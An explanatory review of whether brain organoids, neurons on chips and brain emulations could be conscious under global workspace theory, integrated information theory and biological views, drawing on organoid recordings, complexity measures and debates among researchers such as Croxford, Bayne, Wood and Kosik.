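# Brain organoids, neurons on chips and brain emulations as candidates for consciousness under rival theories

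## What three kinds of theory look for in a brain-like system

Brain organoids, neurons on chips and brain emulations are laboratory systems that reproduce part of a brain's structure or activity. A neural organoid is a three-dimensional tissue, typically a few millimetres across, that grows from stem cells and organises itself to resemble part of a developing brain. A cortical organoid models the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Neurons on a chip are living neurons on an array of electrodes that stimulates them and records their firing. A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The more closely these systems resemble a brain, the harder it is to dismiss the question of whether they have experiences.

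*Phenomenal consciousness* means having experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be the system. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Anything sentient is phenomenally conscious, but it may be possible to be conscious without being sentient, as with a creature that could see a patch of grey but could not feel good or bad about anything. People who worry about harming a tissue culture mostly have sentience in mind, while most theories of consciousness concern experience in general.

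Neither capacity is visible from outside. Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, compare an organoid with a brain-injured patient who cannot move or speak. If a theory has correctly identified the neural mechanisms of consciousness, neurologists can treat the presence of those mechanisms at work as evidence that the patient is conscious. But an organoid, unlike the patient, has no history of conversation and deliberate action, so researchers have only its anatomy and physiology to go on. An accurate emulation of a human brain would insist that it was conscious because the original person would have done so. Its testimony therefore can't settle whether it is conscious until somebody has decided whether copying behaviour is enough for consciousness.

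Any verdict therefore depends on a theory of consciousness. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, cites a 2022 count of 22 neurobiological theories and remarks that new data seem to increase that number rather than reduce it. Three families of theory differ on which facts are relevant. Under global workspace theory, consciousness depends on what a system does with information. Under integrated information theory, it depends on how the system's parts physically affect one another, and under biological views, on the living tissue, the body or the brain region involved.

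### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. In a brain, many specialised processes run at the same time. Some pick out edges, some recognise faces and some retrieve words. Each works on its own material, and nothing that stays inside one of them is conscious. The processes compete to place their results in a shared workspace of small capacity. When a signal passes a threshold, the workspace's neurons amplify and sustain it through recurrent activity, an event researchers call *ignition*. The workspace then sends the winning content to all the specialised processes, so that speech, memory and planning can use it. If the theory is right, being conscious of something consists in this *broadcast*.

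When a word flashes on a screen very briefly, the visual cortex may register it, and the word may even influence a later choice, but without ignition the viewer does not consciously see it and cannot report it. Brain imaging supports this account. *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (Kosik, 2024) summarises findings that activity spreads widely, mostly through the frontal, parietal and medial temporal lobes, when a person consciously sees a stimulus, and stays within the visual cortex when the person does not. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues built a neural version of the theory around such results. In their version, the workspace consists of cortical neurons with long-range connections, many of them in the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

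The location is specific to human brains, though, and the theory's requirement is functional. Owen and colleagues accept that a computer could be conscious under workspace theory if some mechanism in it did the broadcasting. An investigator studying an unfamiliar system would have to find several distinct specialised processes, a bottleneck they compete to pass through, and routes that carry the winner's output back to all of them. Purely local activity would count against consciousness. Specialised processes are hard to identify in a system without senses or limbs, because neuroscientists usually recognise them by what they do. They know Broca's area as a speech area, for example, because it is active when people speak.

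Albantakis objects that it is unclear how much of a workspace is enough for consciousness. She helped develop integrated information theory, so she is not a neutral judge, but the objection is fair. Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that two peripheral neurons attached to a small recurrent workspace would meet the functional criteria as they stand. Supporters of workspace theory generally decline to call such a network conscious, and Dehaene's group had already denied that its own simple model fully described a conscious workspace, but there is no agreement on what is missing. This vagueness matters little in studies of human volunteers, but it matters a good deal for systems that fall somewhere between a handful of neurons and an adult brain.

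Workspace theory best explains *access consciousness*, meaning content that is available for reasoning, speech and deliberate action, but people want to know whether a tissue culture has experiences, including feelings such as pain. It is a further claim that access always brings experience. The theory also gives pleasure and pain no special place, since broadcasting a pain works the same way as broadcasting a colour.

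### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, works in the opposite direction, from experience to physics. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) begin with properties that they take to belong to every conceivable experience. An experience exists for its subject, is specific, forms a unified whole, has definite borders and has an internal structure. They then work out what a physical system would need to account for each property, and express these requirements as claims about cause and effect.

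The starting point is *intrinsic causal power*, the power a system has over its own states. To measure it, an investigator would put the system into each of its possible states, hold everything outside it fixed, and record the probability of each next state. Because this method intervenes on the system rather than observing it running normally, a silent neuron that could have fired still contributes to the experience, while a permanently disabled one contributes nothing.

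Next comes *irreducibility*. The investigator cuts some of the connections between parts of the system, replaces the lost signals with random noise, and measures how much worse the present state now fixes the next one. The calculation also runs backwards, from the present state to its likely cause, and the smaller of the two results counts. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, describe the decisive cut as the system's "weakest link": a whole is only as unified as it is across that cut. For the forward direction, the loss is

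φ = p × log₂(p / p′)

where p is the probability that the intact system gives to its selected next state and p′ is the probability after the cut.

A system of two units shows how the calculation works. Suppose A and B can each be on or off, and each copies the other's last state. If A is on and B is off now, A will certainly be off and B on at the next step, so p is 1. If the wire from A to B is cut and a coin toss sets B instead, B comes on only half the time, so p′ falls to ½ and the loss is log₂(2), or one bit. Cutting the wire from B to A also loses one bit, and cutting both loses two. The pair counts as a single system because every cut causes a loss, whether the calculation runs forwards or backwards.

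If we now remove the wire from B to A and let an outside switch set A, B still copies A. Cutting A's output to B would still lose one bit. Cutting B's output to A loses nothing because there is no such wire, so p′ equals p and the logarithm is zero. The pair's score is the smaller of these two values, so it is zero. B does not affect A, so the two do not form a whole. The same reasoning applies to a one-way network of any size, which is why such *feed-forward* systems cannot be conscious under IIT, whatever they can do.

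Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, made the same comparison with light detectors. One of their devices had a detector and a predictor that fed back to it, and it scored 1 under the mathematics used at the time. They accepted that this made the device conscious, if barely. Its experience would be "it is like this rather than not like this", and a temperature sensor with the same wiring would have the same experience.

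IIT sets the borders of a conscious system by score, not by feedback alone. Overlapping groups of units can all score above zero, but IIT counts only the group with the highest score, which it calls a *complex*. Connected units can therefore form several separate systems. When Marshall and colleagues simulated eight units with at least weak links among all of them, the network split into three complexes: a ring of five units, a pair, and a single unit with a strong connection to itself.

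The last step adds up the irreducible causes and effects of all the parts of a complex, along with the overlaps among them. The total is Φ, the theory's measure of the quantity of consciousness. (Lower-case φ, calculated for the system as a whole, determines which group of units counts as a complex.) Φ depends heavily on how the units are connected, so the number of neurons in a culture is a poor guide to its Φ. Albantakis and colleagues calculated Φ for two networks of six units each. It was 7.65 for a ring in which every unit copied its neighbour and 6,747 for a lattice of units with different, partly overlapping connections. They use similar reasoning to explain why the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex but consists largely of separate modules, seems to contribute nothing to experience.

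In IIT, physical wiring matters, and software cannot replace it. Albantakis and colleagues describe three circuits that each count eight coins and then open a gate. Each has three on-off units and runs through an equivalent cycle of eight states, so nobody could tell them apart just by feeding them coins. But one has a Φ of 21.01 and another a Φ of 3.64. In the third, one unit drives the other two but receives no input from them, so the circuit splits into smaller complexes. A program specifies the order of computational states but does not change the computer's physical connections. Tononi and Koch (2014) therefore conclude in *Consciousness* that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that IIT presupposes no biological basis for consciousness, so an artificial device with brain-like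 physical feedback could qualify as conscious under the theory.

Critics have used this feature to argue against the theory. Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that, because a feed-forward network can reproduce the behaviour of any discrete recurrent system, no observation of behaviour could support a theory that calls one conscious and the other not. Albantakis answers that healthy adults can check reports of experience against experience itself, which the unconscious replica could not do. This answer has some force for human volunteers, but it does not help with a dish of cells, which neither reports experience nor checks such reports.

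A more practical problem is that nobody has ever computed Φ for a real physical system. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain that the formula works only if the next state depends on the present state alone. Brain activity, as usually modelled, also depends on earlier states, so the formula gives no value for brains. Computing Φ also requires searching through every way of dividing matter into units and time into steps, and nobody has worked out how to do this. The mathematics is still changing too. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* revises the φ of the worked example by adding a term for how many potential states a system provides for itself.

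Researchers can measure a stand-in for Φ, the perturbational complexity index. They send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record how varied the electrical response is. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking rest, and clinicians use it to assess unresponsive patients. Barrett and colleagues call it a proxy rather than an approximation, because no bound connects it to Φ. They add that the results arguably fit workspace theory equally well. They also doubt that IIT could capture a capacity for suffering. The theory's list of essential properties of experience leaves out mood and feeling because experiences without them are conceivable, so even a high Φ would not show that a system was sentient.

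### Three biological views

People who say that consciousness is biological may mean quite different things, and the differences matter mainly for cultures of neurons and simulated brains.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that running a program could never be sufficient for a mind, because a program only manipulates symbols by their form. He compared simulating a mind to simulating a rainstorm, which makes nothing wet. In his view, brains produce minds through the causal powers of their tissue, much as stomachs digest food through theirs. He allowed that some other material might have equivalent powers, but left it to science to discover what those powers are. IIT also rejects consciousness in software, but it attributes the problem to the pattern of physical interactions in a conventional computer, which a different arrangement of the same silicon could fix.

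Anil Seth, who co-wrote the paper by Barrett and colleagues, ties consciousness to a living body that maintains itself. In *Being You* (2021), he describes the brain as an organ that continually predicts and regulates the body's condition, including its heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry, and argues that experience arises from this regulation, which keeps the body alive. If so, living neurons would not be enough without a body to regulate. Kosik presents a related objection to the idea that organoids could be conscious. A fetal brain receives blood from a beating heart, hunger signals from a gut and feedback from moving limbs, while an organoid has never received any of these.

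The living-body view combines two distinct requirements. The first is a body that acts on its surroundings and feels the result, for which engineers can build a crude substitute with electrodes and a simulated world. The second is a body whose survival depends on its own regulation. A simulated world doesn't provide this, because the incubator and the person who changes the culture medium keep the cells alive whatever the cells do. Each cell does maintain its own chemistry, but the living-body view is usually not stated in enough detail to settle whether self-maintenance at that scale could be enough.

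Of the views covered here, Björn Merker's bears most directly on sentience. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), he argued that the upper brainstem, which lies beneath the cortex and helps to control wakefulness, orientation and basic drives, can support a form of consciousness by itself. His most striking evidence came from children born with almost no cortex, who still wake and sleep, smile, and show pleasure or distress at what happens around them. Sceptics reply that these expressions may be reflexes, and that some of the children keep remnants of cortex. If Merker is right, a piece of cortex on its own may lack the structures that produce feeling.

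A theory can trace feeling to the brainstem without requiring living matter. Mark Solms does so in *The Hidden Spring* (2021), and he thinks an engineered system could in principle reproduce what the brainstem does. He could therefore take seriously an emulation that Searle would dismiss.

### Strict and permissive flags

A theory *flags* a system if the system may be conscious, assuming the theory is true. A *strict flag* requires evidence that the system meets the theory's conditions, while a *permissive flag* requires only that nobody can rule this out. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on *synthetic phenomenology*, the creation of conscious experience by engineering. Disagreement between theories is an obvious reason to resist such a ban, but that reason would not apply to a system that every theory flagged.

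Standards can differ widely within workspace theory. Albantakis borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. On a "cautious" reading, global broadcast is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans, and nothing follows about anything else. On an "ambitious" reading, specialised modules that compete for a workspace, together with a capacity for global broadcast, are evidence of consciousness wherever they occur. Only the ambitious reading can produce a strict flag for a laboratory system. Permissive flags are easy to get because conditions this loose exclude so little.

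IIT has a similar split. Barrett and colleagues separate a "weak" version, which looks for measurable correlates of consciousness in particular experiments, from a "strong" version, which identifies experience with the theory's mathematical quantities everywhere. The evidence from sleep and anaesthesia supports the weak version at least as well as the strong one, but the weak version can't be used to judge organoids or emulations. For both theories, the version with better evidence doesn't apply to these systems. If a strict flag under strong IIT requires a value of Φ, no system can currently receive one, since no one has calculated Φ even for a waking human brain. Only indirect evidence is available, such as dense two-way connections among specialised units. A permissive flag is still useful, because the theory excludes one-way networks.

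IIT excludes less than it may seem to. Barrett and colleagues take it to imply that all matter belongs to some complex, though most complexes are tiny and have almost no content. Albantakis denies that the theory attributes consciousness indiscriminately, but if a tiny amount of experience somewhere in a culture were enough to flag it as a candidate for consciousness, the dish holding it would qualify too. An IIT flag is therefore informative only if it means that a substantial part of the system forms one complex with a rich structure.

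Biological views are easier to apply at the permissive standard, because a microscope and some genetic markers can show whether a culture contains living neurons or brainstem-type cells. Strict flags are much harder to justify, because Searle and Seth say more about what consciousness needs than about what would suffice for it, and brainstem-type cells are not yet a working brainstem. Even living neural tissue inside a living body may not be sufficient, since the cerebellum fits that description and people born without one are still conscious.

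## Cortical organoids that produce brain-like electrical waves

Cortical organoids became central to the debate about consciousness in 2019, when Trujillo, Gao and colleagues in San Diego compared their electrical activity with that of premature babies. The team recorded organoids for ten months and reported in *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network* that some features of the activity changed with age much as they do in infants. These organoids have no senses and no body, so the argument over them is about what consciousness needs besides neural tissue.

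### How a cortical organoid grows

Researchers turn a few skin or blood cells into stem cells, which can develop into any kind of tissue. Trujillo and colleagues put about four million stem cells into a well of a culture plate and kept the plate rotating, so that the cells clumped into floating spheres. They added two chemicals that steer stem cells towards becoming neural tissue, then a series of growth factors that made the young cells multiply and helped them mature. After about a month, the organoids needed little except fresh culture medium every three or four days.

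The cells arranged themselves so that dividing cells lined a central cavity, as they do in an embryo, and neurons typical of the cortex's lower and upper layers collected around them. At one month, more than 70% of the cells were still precursors. By three to six months, most were either glia, the brain's support cells, or neurons that excite their neighbours. Neurons that inhibit their neighbours appeared mainly after six months and made up about 15% of the neurons by the tenth month.

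Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, distinguish *regionalised* organoids, which researchers steer towards a single brain region, from *unguided* ones, which develop several regions on their own. Cortical organoids are regionalised. Unguided organoids have more of a brain's variety, but their regions form in random places, and some are duplicated or missing.

The organoids in the San Diego laboratory are about the size of sesame seeds, and Trujillo and colleagues put theirs at roughly a millionth of the size of a human brain. According to Owen and colleagues, human brain organoids can contain up to tens of millions of neurons. A honeybee's brain has about one million, and a human brain has about 86 billion. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, place the most advanced organoids above the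 cockroach and well below the adult mouse.

Comparing organoids with bees by size leaves out how their neurons are connected. A bee finds flowers, remembers where they are and flies home using neurons that connect to its eyes, antennae and wings, while an organoid's neurons connect only to one another. Still, people who attribute experience to insects can't dismiss organoids on size alone. In Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?*, the developmental biologist Madeline Lancaster says that if a fly is conscious, it is conceivable that an organoid could be.

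Most organoids have no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients must soak in from the surface, and the centre often contains no cells. Most also lack microglia, the brain's immune cells. A cortical organoid has no brainstem and no thalamus, the structure that relays sensory signals to the cortex and helps keep it active. Kosik adds that organoid cells never fully mature and do not reproduce the enlarged upper layers of the human cortex, whose dense local circuits do much of the cortex's computing.

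Some of these gaps are narrowing. Wood and colleagues describe early work on capillary networks and on organoids that contain microglia. In 2017 Paola Arlotta's group at Harvard reported organoids that contained light-sensitive cells and whose neurons fired when exposed to light. Arlotta took this to mean that the cells could form the necessary circuits, not that the organoids could see.

### Ten months of recordings

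Trujillo and colleagues placed organoids in eight wells, each with 64 electrodes in its floor, and recorded their spontaneous activity every week. The electrodes picked up the firing of nearby groups of neurons and the slower voltage changes that many cells produce together, but were too sparse to follow individual neurons.

At two months the organoids were silent most of the time, with short bursts of synchronized firing at very regular intervals of about 20 seconds. From four months, each burst had a second peak 300 to 500 milliseconds after the first, and by six months the repeated peaks formed a rhythm of two to three cycles per second. By ten months the gaps between bursts had become about as irregular as the gaps between random events.

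Simpler balls of neurons did not produce this rhythm. Drugs that blocked the receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, stopped the synchronised bursts. Blocking the inhibitory transmitter GABA made the bursts more frequent but removed their echoes. The rhythm therefore depended on both excitatory and inhibitory signalling between neurons, as many rhythms in a living brain do.

During bursts, high-frequency signals, which reflect the firing of many neurons, also grew stronger and weaker in step with the slow wave. Neuroscientists have proposed that such coupling coordinates the flow of information between brain regions. Trujillo and colleagues reported the coupling but did not claim that it served this function in organoids.

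### The comparison with premature babies

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In very premature babies, the EEG alternates between silence and bursts of strong, slow waves that last a few seconds, a pattern called *tracé discontinu*. The silences disappear as the baby approaches full term. Because the organoids also alternated between silence and bursts, the team tested how similar the two patterns were.

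The team used a public dataset of 567 data points from 39 premature infants, aged 24 to 38 weeks from the mother's last period. Scalp recordings differ physically from those made by electrodes touching the tissue, so the team kept only 12 of the dataset's 23 features. Most of these concerned timing, such as how often bursts came and how long they lasted. The team trained a regression model to estimate an infant's age from these features, then applied it to the organoids without further training.

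For organoids younger than 25 weeks, the model's age estimates were poor and widely scattered. After 25 weeks, the average estimate followed the organoids' real age much more closely. The estimates did not rise significantly with age in mouse neurons, flat cultures of human neurons or cultured cells from human fetal brains. Because the model could not track age even in cells from real fetal brains, its output is not a general measure of how closely a tissue resembles a fetal brain.

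Bursts per hour rose with age at similar rates in organoids and infants, but the typical length of a burst followed different trends. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that part of the timetable of early brain activity may be genetic, since the organoids' activity developed without a body or a womb. They state that they are not claiming an organoid works like a newborn's cortex. Kosik doubts that a small piece of organoid tissue can have a developmental age in the way a fetal brain does, given how genes control the timing of brain development.

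A closer match would not settle whether an organoid is conscious either, because nobody knows whether a baby at that stage is conscious. According to Scientific American, some researchers consider a premature infant's brain activity too simple to count as conscious. Croxford and Bayne point out that *tracé discontinu* may have no direct role in consciousness and may only prepare the brain for later development.

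Experiments on adult cortex suggest that the organoids' bursts, separated by silence, may instead be what cortex does at any age when no signals reach it from elsewhere. *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, by Bayne, Seth and Massimini, describes studies in which researchers cut the connections between a slab of cortex and the rest of the brain. Slabs of about 10 by 6 millimetres became active only once every 10 to 33 seconds, a range that includes the two-month organoids' rate of one burst every 20 seconds. Larger slabs settled into a slow wave of about one cycle per second, which resembles dreamless sleep. The match in rate between the smaller slabs and the organoids could be a coincidence.

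### Workspaces and integrated information in an organoid

Owen and colleagues explain that, under workspace theory, an organoid would be capable of consciousness if it had a workspace, specialised systems and connections between them, and it would be conscious during a broadcast. The parts would not have to match adult anatomy. The workspace in a human brain depends on connections several centimetres long, which cannot fit into a few millimetres of tissue, but shorter ones might do the same job in a smaller system.

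A burst that sweeps through a whole organoid looks a little like ignition in workspace theory. Wood and colleagues suggest that large-scale signalling of this sort is already present to some extent, and that its growth will make scepticism harder to defend. But workspace theory also requires the signal to carry one content that has been selected over competing contents and that specialised processes can use. Nobody has identified competing contents in a cortical organoid, or processes that use the selected one. Synchrony alone is poor evidence of consciousness, since an epileptic seizure can synchronise much of a brain while the patient is unconscious.

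Owen and colleagues also ask what information could enter such a workspace. Without eyes or ears, an organoid would have no sights or sounds to broadcast, and it is unclear what would make its activity count as information about anything. A cortical organoid therefore doesn't get a strict flag under workspace theory. It could get a permissive flag only if a few loosely specialised groups of neurons were enough, which the theory's supporters have not settled.

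Under integrated information theory, an organoid with enough two-way connections could have experiences without receiving any signals from the world or acting on it. Sensory input may have shaped its connections during development, but Φ depends only on the connections that now exist. On Owen and colleagues' account of the theory, the organoid would feel pain only if its causal structure contained the same kinds of relations that correspond to pain in a human brain.

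They also point out that nothing in the theory's mathematics refers to neurons, which has the awkward consequence that a kidney organoid could be conscious if its cells interacted in the right way. A supporter of the theory would have to accept this or hope that only cortical neurons have the required structure.

Christof Koch, a leading advocate of the theory, doubted in 2020 that any existing organoid could reach its threshold for consciousness, though he conceded that a more advanced one might. Scientific American gives the threshold as any Φ above zero, which even two neurons that affect each other can reach. Koch's doubt therefore makes more sense if he meant that no substantial part of an organoid was likely to form one richly structured complex. Nobody can check this, because the obstacles that prevent anyone from calculating Φ for a brain also apply to cultured tissue. Owen and colleagues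 discuss measuring Φ in organoids only as a future possibility.

### Measuring the complexity of a response

The perturbational complexity index (PCI), the stand-in for Φ that clinicians use with unresponsive patients, is a more practical test. After the magnetic pulse, an investigator records the response at many points over time. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* describes how a statistical test then turns the recording into a table of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the response was significant. A compression algorithm, like those that shrink computer files, measures how many distinct patterns the table contains. The investigator repeats the procedure at several sites and keeps the highest score.

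*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* gives the formula as

PCI = LZ / C, where C = L × H / log₂ L

LZ is the Lempel-Ziv complexity, roughly the number of distinct patterns in the table. L is the number of entries, and H is their entropy, which is 1 when ones and zeros are equally common and lower otherwise. C is the complexity of a random table with the same length and share of ones. For a table of 1,000 entries, half of them ones, C is about 100, so a response with 50 distinct patterns would score 0.5. A response scores high if it spreads widely and takes different forms in different places, and low if it repeats the same pattern everywhere, because repetition compresses well.

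The test is attractive for organoids because it does not require a subject to see, hear, move or understand instructions. *‘Consciousnessoids’* proposes using it on them and argues that even a long run of negative results would be useful. Kosik wrote in 2024 that no results from the test on organoids were available. Magnetic stimulation of something so small is difficult, but he suggests that a grid of electrodes could both stimulate and record. This is plausible, since researchers already use versions of the index with electrodes inside animals' brains.

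Versions of the index also exist for simpler tissue. *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity* reports an experiment on slices of cortex, which tend to produce slow waves like those of deep sleep. The average index was 0.103 during the slow waves and 0.141 once the slices entered a less synchronised state that mimics wakefulness. However, the index did not rise steadily with desynchronisation, since slices treated with two activating chemicals were still partly rhythmic but scored no lower than the most desynchronised ones. Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, adapted the approach to separated cortical neurons that had grown new connections on an electrode array.

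The main difficulty in applying the test to organoids is that a higher index may not indicate consciousness. Few people would say that the slices woke up when theirs rose. Researchers calibrated the test on people whose consciousness they could confirm by other means, such as asking them. Croxford and Bayne argue that organoids differ too much from people for the same cut-off to apply, and researchers cannot calibrate a new one on organoids, whose consciousness they cannot confirm independently. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, raised related doubts about using such measures on disconnected tissue. It would be startling if an organoid scored as high as a waking adult, but researchers would still need a theory to interpret the score.

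### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues use the phrase *island of awareness* for a stream of consciousness that receives nothing from the senses or the body and cannot express itself in movement. Several medical conditions come close. At some doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from the body and the outside world, yet patients may have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, paralysis can become complete while sensation almost disappears, and some patients later recall having been vividly conscious. A true island could never report its experiences, but these patients can because their connections to the world returned.

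"Are There Islands of Awareness?" considers three candidates. The first is a damaged hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected to treat severe epilepsy but left in the skull with its blood supply intact. Anil Seth told Scientific American that "very little, if anything" is known about what happens inside it. The second is the pig brain from a Yale experiment that restored some cellular functions up to four hours after death, using a solution that suppressed neural activity. The third is the organoid, which, unlike the other two, was never part of an animal that could see, feel and act.

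Tim Bayne, who co-wrote that article in 2020, used this difference in 2024 to make a case against organoid consciousness. Croxford and Bayne argue that a brain has a real chance of being conscious only if it has a history of sensing and acting through a body. They don't claim that experience extends into the body, or that the brain must stay connected to it. A dreaming person isn't a counterexample, because the dreamer's brain developed while interacting with the world.

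Croxford and Bayne start from the fact that many brain states, such as dreamless sleep, do not support consciousness. To find out which ones do, researchers must study brains that are known to be conscious, and all of these developed in bodies. Genes lay down the first connections between neurons, but bodily activity and sensation then strengthen some and remove others. As evidence, they note that people born with cataracts in both eyes never see sharply and have trouble perceiving shapes if surgeons remove the cataracts only after the age of ten, while people who develop cataracts as adults can recover normal vision immediately after surgery, even if they have had them for decades.

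The cataract evidence is not enough to support Croxford and Bayne's developmental argument. People born with cataracts were conscious all along and could still see something after surgery, so missing input damaged a particular ability without preventing experience. Every known conscious brain has had a blood supply as well as a body, so the shared history of embodiment does not by itself show which common feature matters. Some development also clearly continues without a body. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* reports that, after two and a half months, gene activity in cortical organoids resembled that of a fetal brain at 19 to 24 weeks. But neither this nor the rhythms that Trujillo and colleagues recorded shows that the organisation needed for consciousness can develop in isolation, so Croxford and Bayne's argument still has some force.

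They also argue from representation. Most theories, including workspace theory, take conscious states to represent something, such as a colour or the position of a limb. A physical pattern represents something only if some system uses it that way. Seaweed on a beach that happens to spell a word means nothing unless somebody reads it. A plastic model of the cortex's map of the body has the right layout but doesn't represent an arm. Croxford and Bayne think it extremely unlikely that anything in a current organoid uses its activity as a representation.

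This argument is stronger against workspace theory than against IIT, because a workspace needs content to broadcast. It also bears on Björn Merker's brainstem theory. On Croxford and Bayne's reading, brainstem tissue produces experience when it combines information about the body's condition with information about its surroundings. Brainstem tissue in a dish would have neither. They allow that one part of an organoid might someday use another part's activity as a representation, but they doubt it, again because the organoid lacks input from a body or an environment. The two arguments are therefore less independent than they seem.

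Croxford and Bayne accept that IIT does not require embodiment or representation, but reply that it also allows experience in thermostats, so anyone who takes precautions for organoids because of IIT should take them for thermostats too. Supporters could reasonably answer that, under IIT, consciousness comes in degrees, and that they can reserve their concern for systems with a large Φ. In practice, this does not help them much with organoids, because they cannot say how large an organoid's Φ is.

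Other biological views disagree about organoids. John Searle's position allows that an organoid could be conscious, because its living human neurons may have whatever causal powers the brain uses, though nobody knows how much organisation those powers need. Seth's view gives more weight to the organoid's lack of a body. In an interview with Undark (2025), Matthew Owen, the lead author of the article on neurobiological theories, discussed a stronger objection. If the whole person is conscious, and not the brain, an organoid could never be conscious because it is only a part. But an organoid grows separately and was never part of the person who donated the cells, so someone who takes this view still has to explain why it is a part and not a very simple organism.

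### Whether confident dismissal is premature

Wood and colleagues object to scientists who treat the question of organoid consciousness as settled. They compare brain organoids to heart organoids, which begin to beat once mature enough. Brain organoids follow the same genetic programme as a developing brain and already show several of its functions, so Wood and colleagues ask why consciousness alone should never appear. They conclude that the burden of proof lies with the sceptics, particularly since nobody knows exactly what consciousness requires and many of the limits on organoid growth look temporary.

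A heart organoid beats, but it does not pump blood around a body. Consciousness might be like beating, which heart tissue does by itself, or like pumping, which requires the rest of the circulation. Wood and colleagues' argument works only if consciousness is like beating, and Croxford and Bayne think it is more like pumping. Moving the burden of proof does not settle which of them is right.

Wood and colleagues also note that organoids can reach patterns of gene activity like those of a fetus at up to 24 weeks. Between 24 and 28 weeks, the fetal thalamus connects to the cortex, and some researchers think conscious pain depends on this connection. A cortical organoid has no thalamus, so it cannot form the connection however mature its gene activity appears. Wood and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and restrict their case to organoids with several regions. Trujillo and colleagues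 recorded waves from organoids that did not have several regions, but Wood and colleagues still cite the waves' similarities to infant EEG in support of their argument.

Kosik is one of the sceptics they answer, but he stops short of a flat denial. His title includes the word "yet", and he expects the question to become more serious as organoids gain bodies and more brain-like circuits. He has also done laboratory work in the field, as a co-author of Sharf, van der Molen and colleagues (2022), *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*. He reports that organoids contain a fairly stable core of neurons that marks each burst, along with more variable neurons that might later form new associations. He interprets this as a framework that is ready to record experience before the organoids have had any.

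For that reason Kosik denies that an organoid is an island of awareness, since "there is nothing to be aware of". This argument is persuasive if consciousness always needs content that comes, or once came, from outside. It does not rule out consciousness under IIT, which identifies the content of an experience with the system's own causal structure. Kosik leaves open whether consciousness can exist without content. He does show that present organoids fall far short of the anatomy that most theories describe, and the only exception he makes, doubtfully, is for IIT.

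*Integrating neural organoids and AI* offers another reason for doubt. Surgeons and researchers remove pieces of brain tissue that can be larger than an organoid, with mature circuits that may even have stored memories. People generally regard such tissue as unconscious, so it would be odd to worry about the organoid first. The comparison shows an inconsistency in ordinary attitudes, but it does not prove that the removed tissue has no experience.

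Jonathan Birch addresses sentience more directly. He calls a system a *sentience candidate* if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility, so that people should consider precautions. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, Birch (2024) is sceptical about current organoids because they lack a working brainstem, and there is a consensus that brain-dead people are not sentient. But he also sees warning signs that research may create sentience in the near future.

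How strongly the lack of a brainstem counts against consciousness in an organoid depends on what the brainstem does. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. The brainstem and other deep structures might only switch the cortex into a suitable state, in which case electrical or chemical stimulation could replace them. The slice experiments show that chemicals can move isolated cortex out of a sleep-like rhythm. Alternatively, activity in these structures might be part of consciousness itself, as Merker's theory implies, in which case stimulation could not replace them.

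Researchers also have reasons to make organoids more like brains. Alysson Muotri, who leads the San Diego laboratory, wants to study conditions such as autism and epilepsy, both of which his son has, and told Scientific American that he might need an organoid that becomes conscious. Croxford and Bayne exclude organoids with robotic bodies or animal hosts from their argument, while Wood and colleagues include single-region organoids in theirs once researchers fuse them. The two papers therefore differ least on isolated cortical organoids.

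## Joined organoids and organoids transplanted into animals

Much of the case against consciousness in organoids rests on what they lack. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, from the November 2025 Asilomar Conference of scientists, ethicists and lawyers in California, gives a typical list: no connections between thalamus and cortex, no sense organs, no means of acting and no internal environment to regulate. Researchers are now adding these missing parts, mainly because organoids without them are poor models of disease. Some fuse different organoids into an *assembloid*, in which neurons connect across the joins. Others transplant organoids into the brains of living animals.

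### A pain pathway in a dish

When someone burns a finger, the signal travels from nerve cells beside the spine to the spinal cord, then to the thalamus, and then to the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch. Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford grew a human organoid for each of these four regions, as Goldman (2025) describes in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain treatment*. Each organoid was a little under 2.5 millimetres across and contained close to a million cells. The team laid the four in a row, and after about 100 days they had fused into a strip about a centimetre long.

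Waves of activity then began to run spontaneously along the strip, from the sensory organoid to the cortical one. When the team applied capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, to the sensory organoid, waves followed immediately.

The team also altered Nav1.7, a sodium channel that is common on sensory neurons outside the brain and scarce elsewhere. Rare mutations in this channel make some people oversensitive to pain and leave others unable to feel it. Assembloids with an oversensitivity mutation produced more frequent waves. When the team disabled the channel, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the other three organoids no longer fired in step with them.

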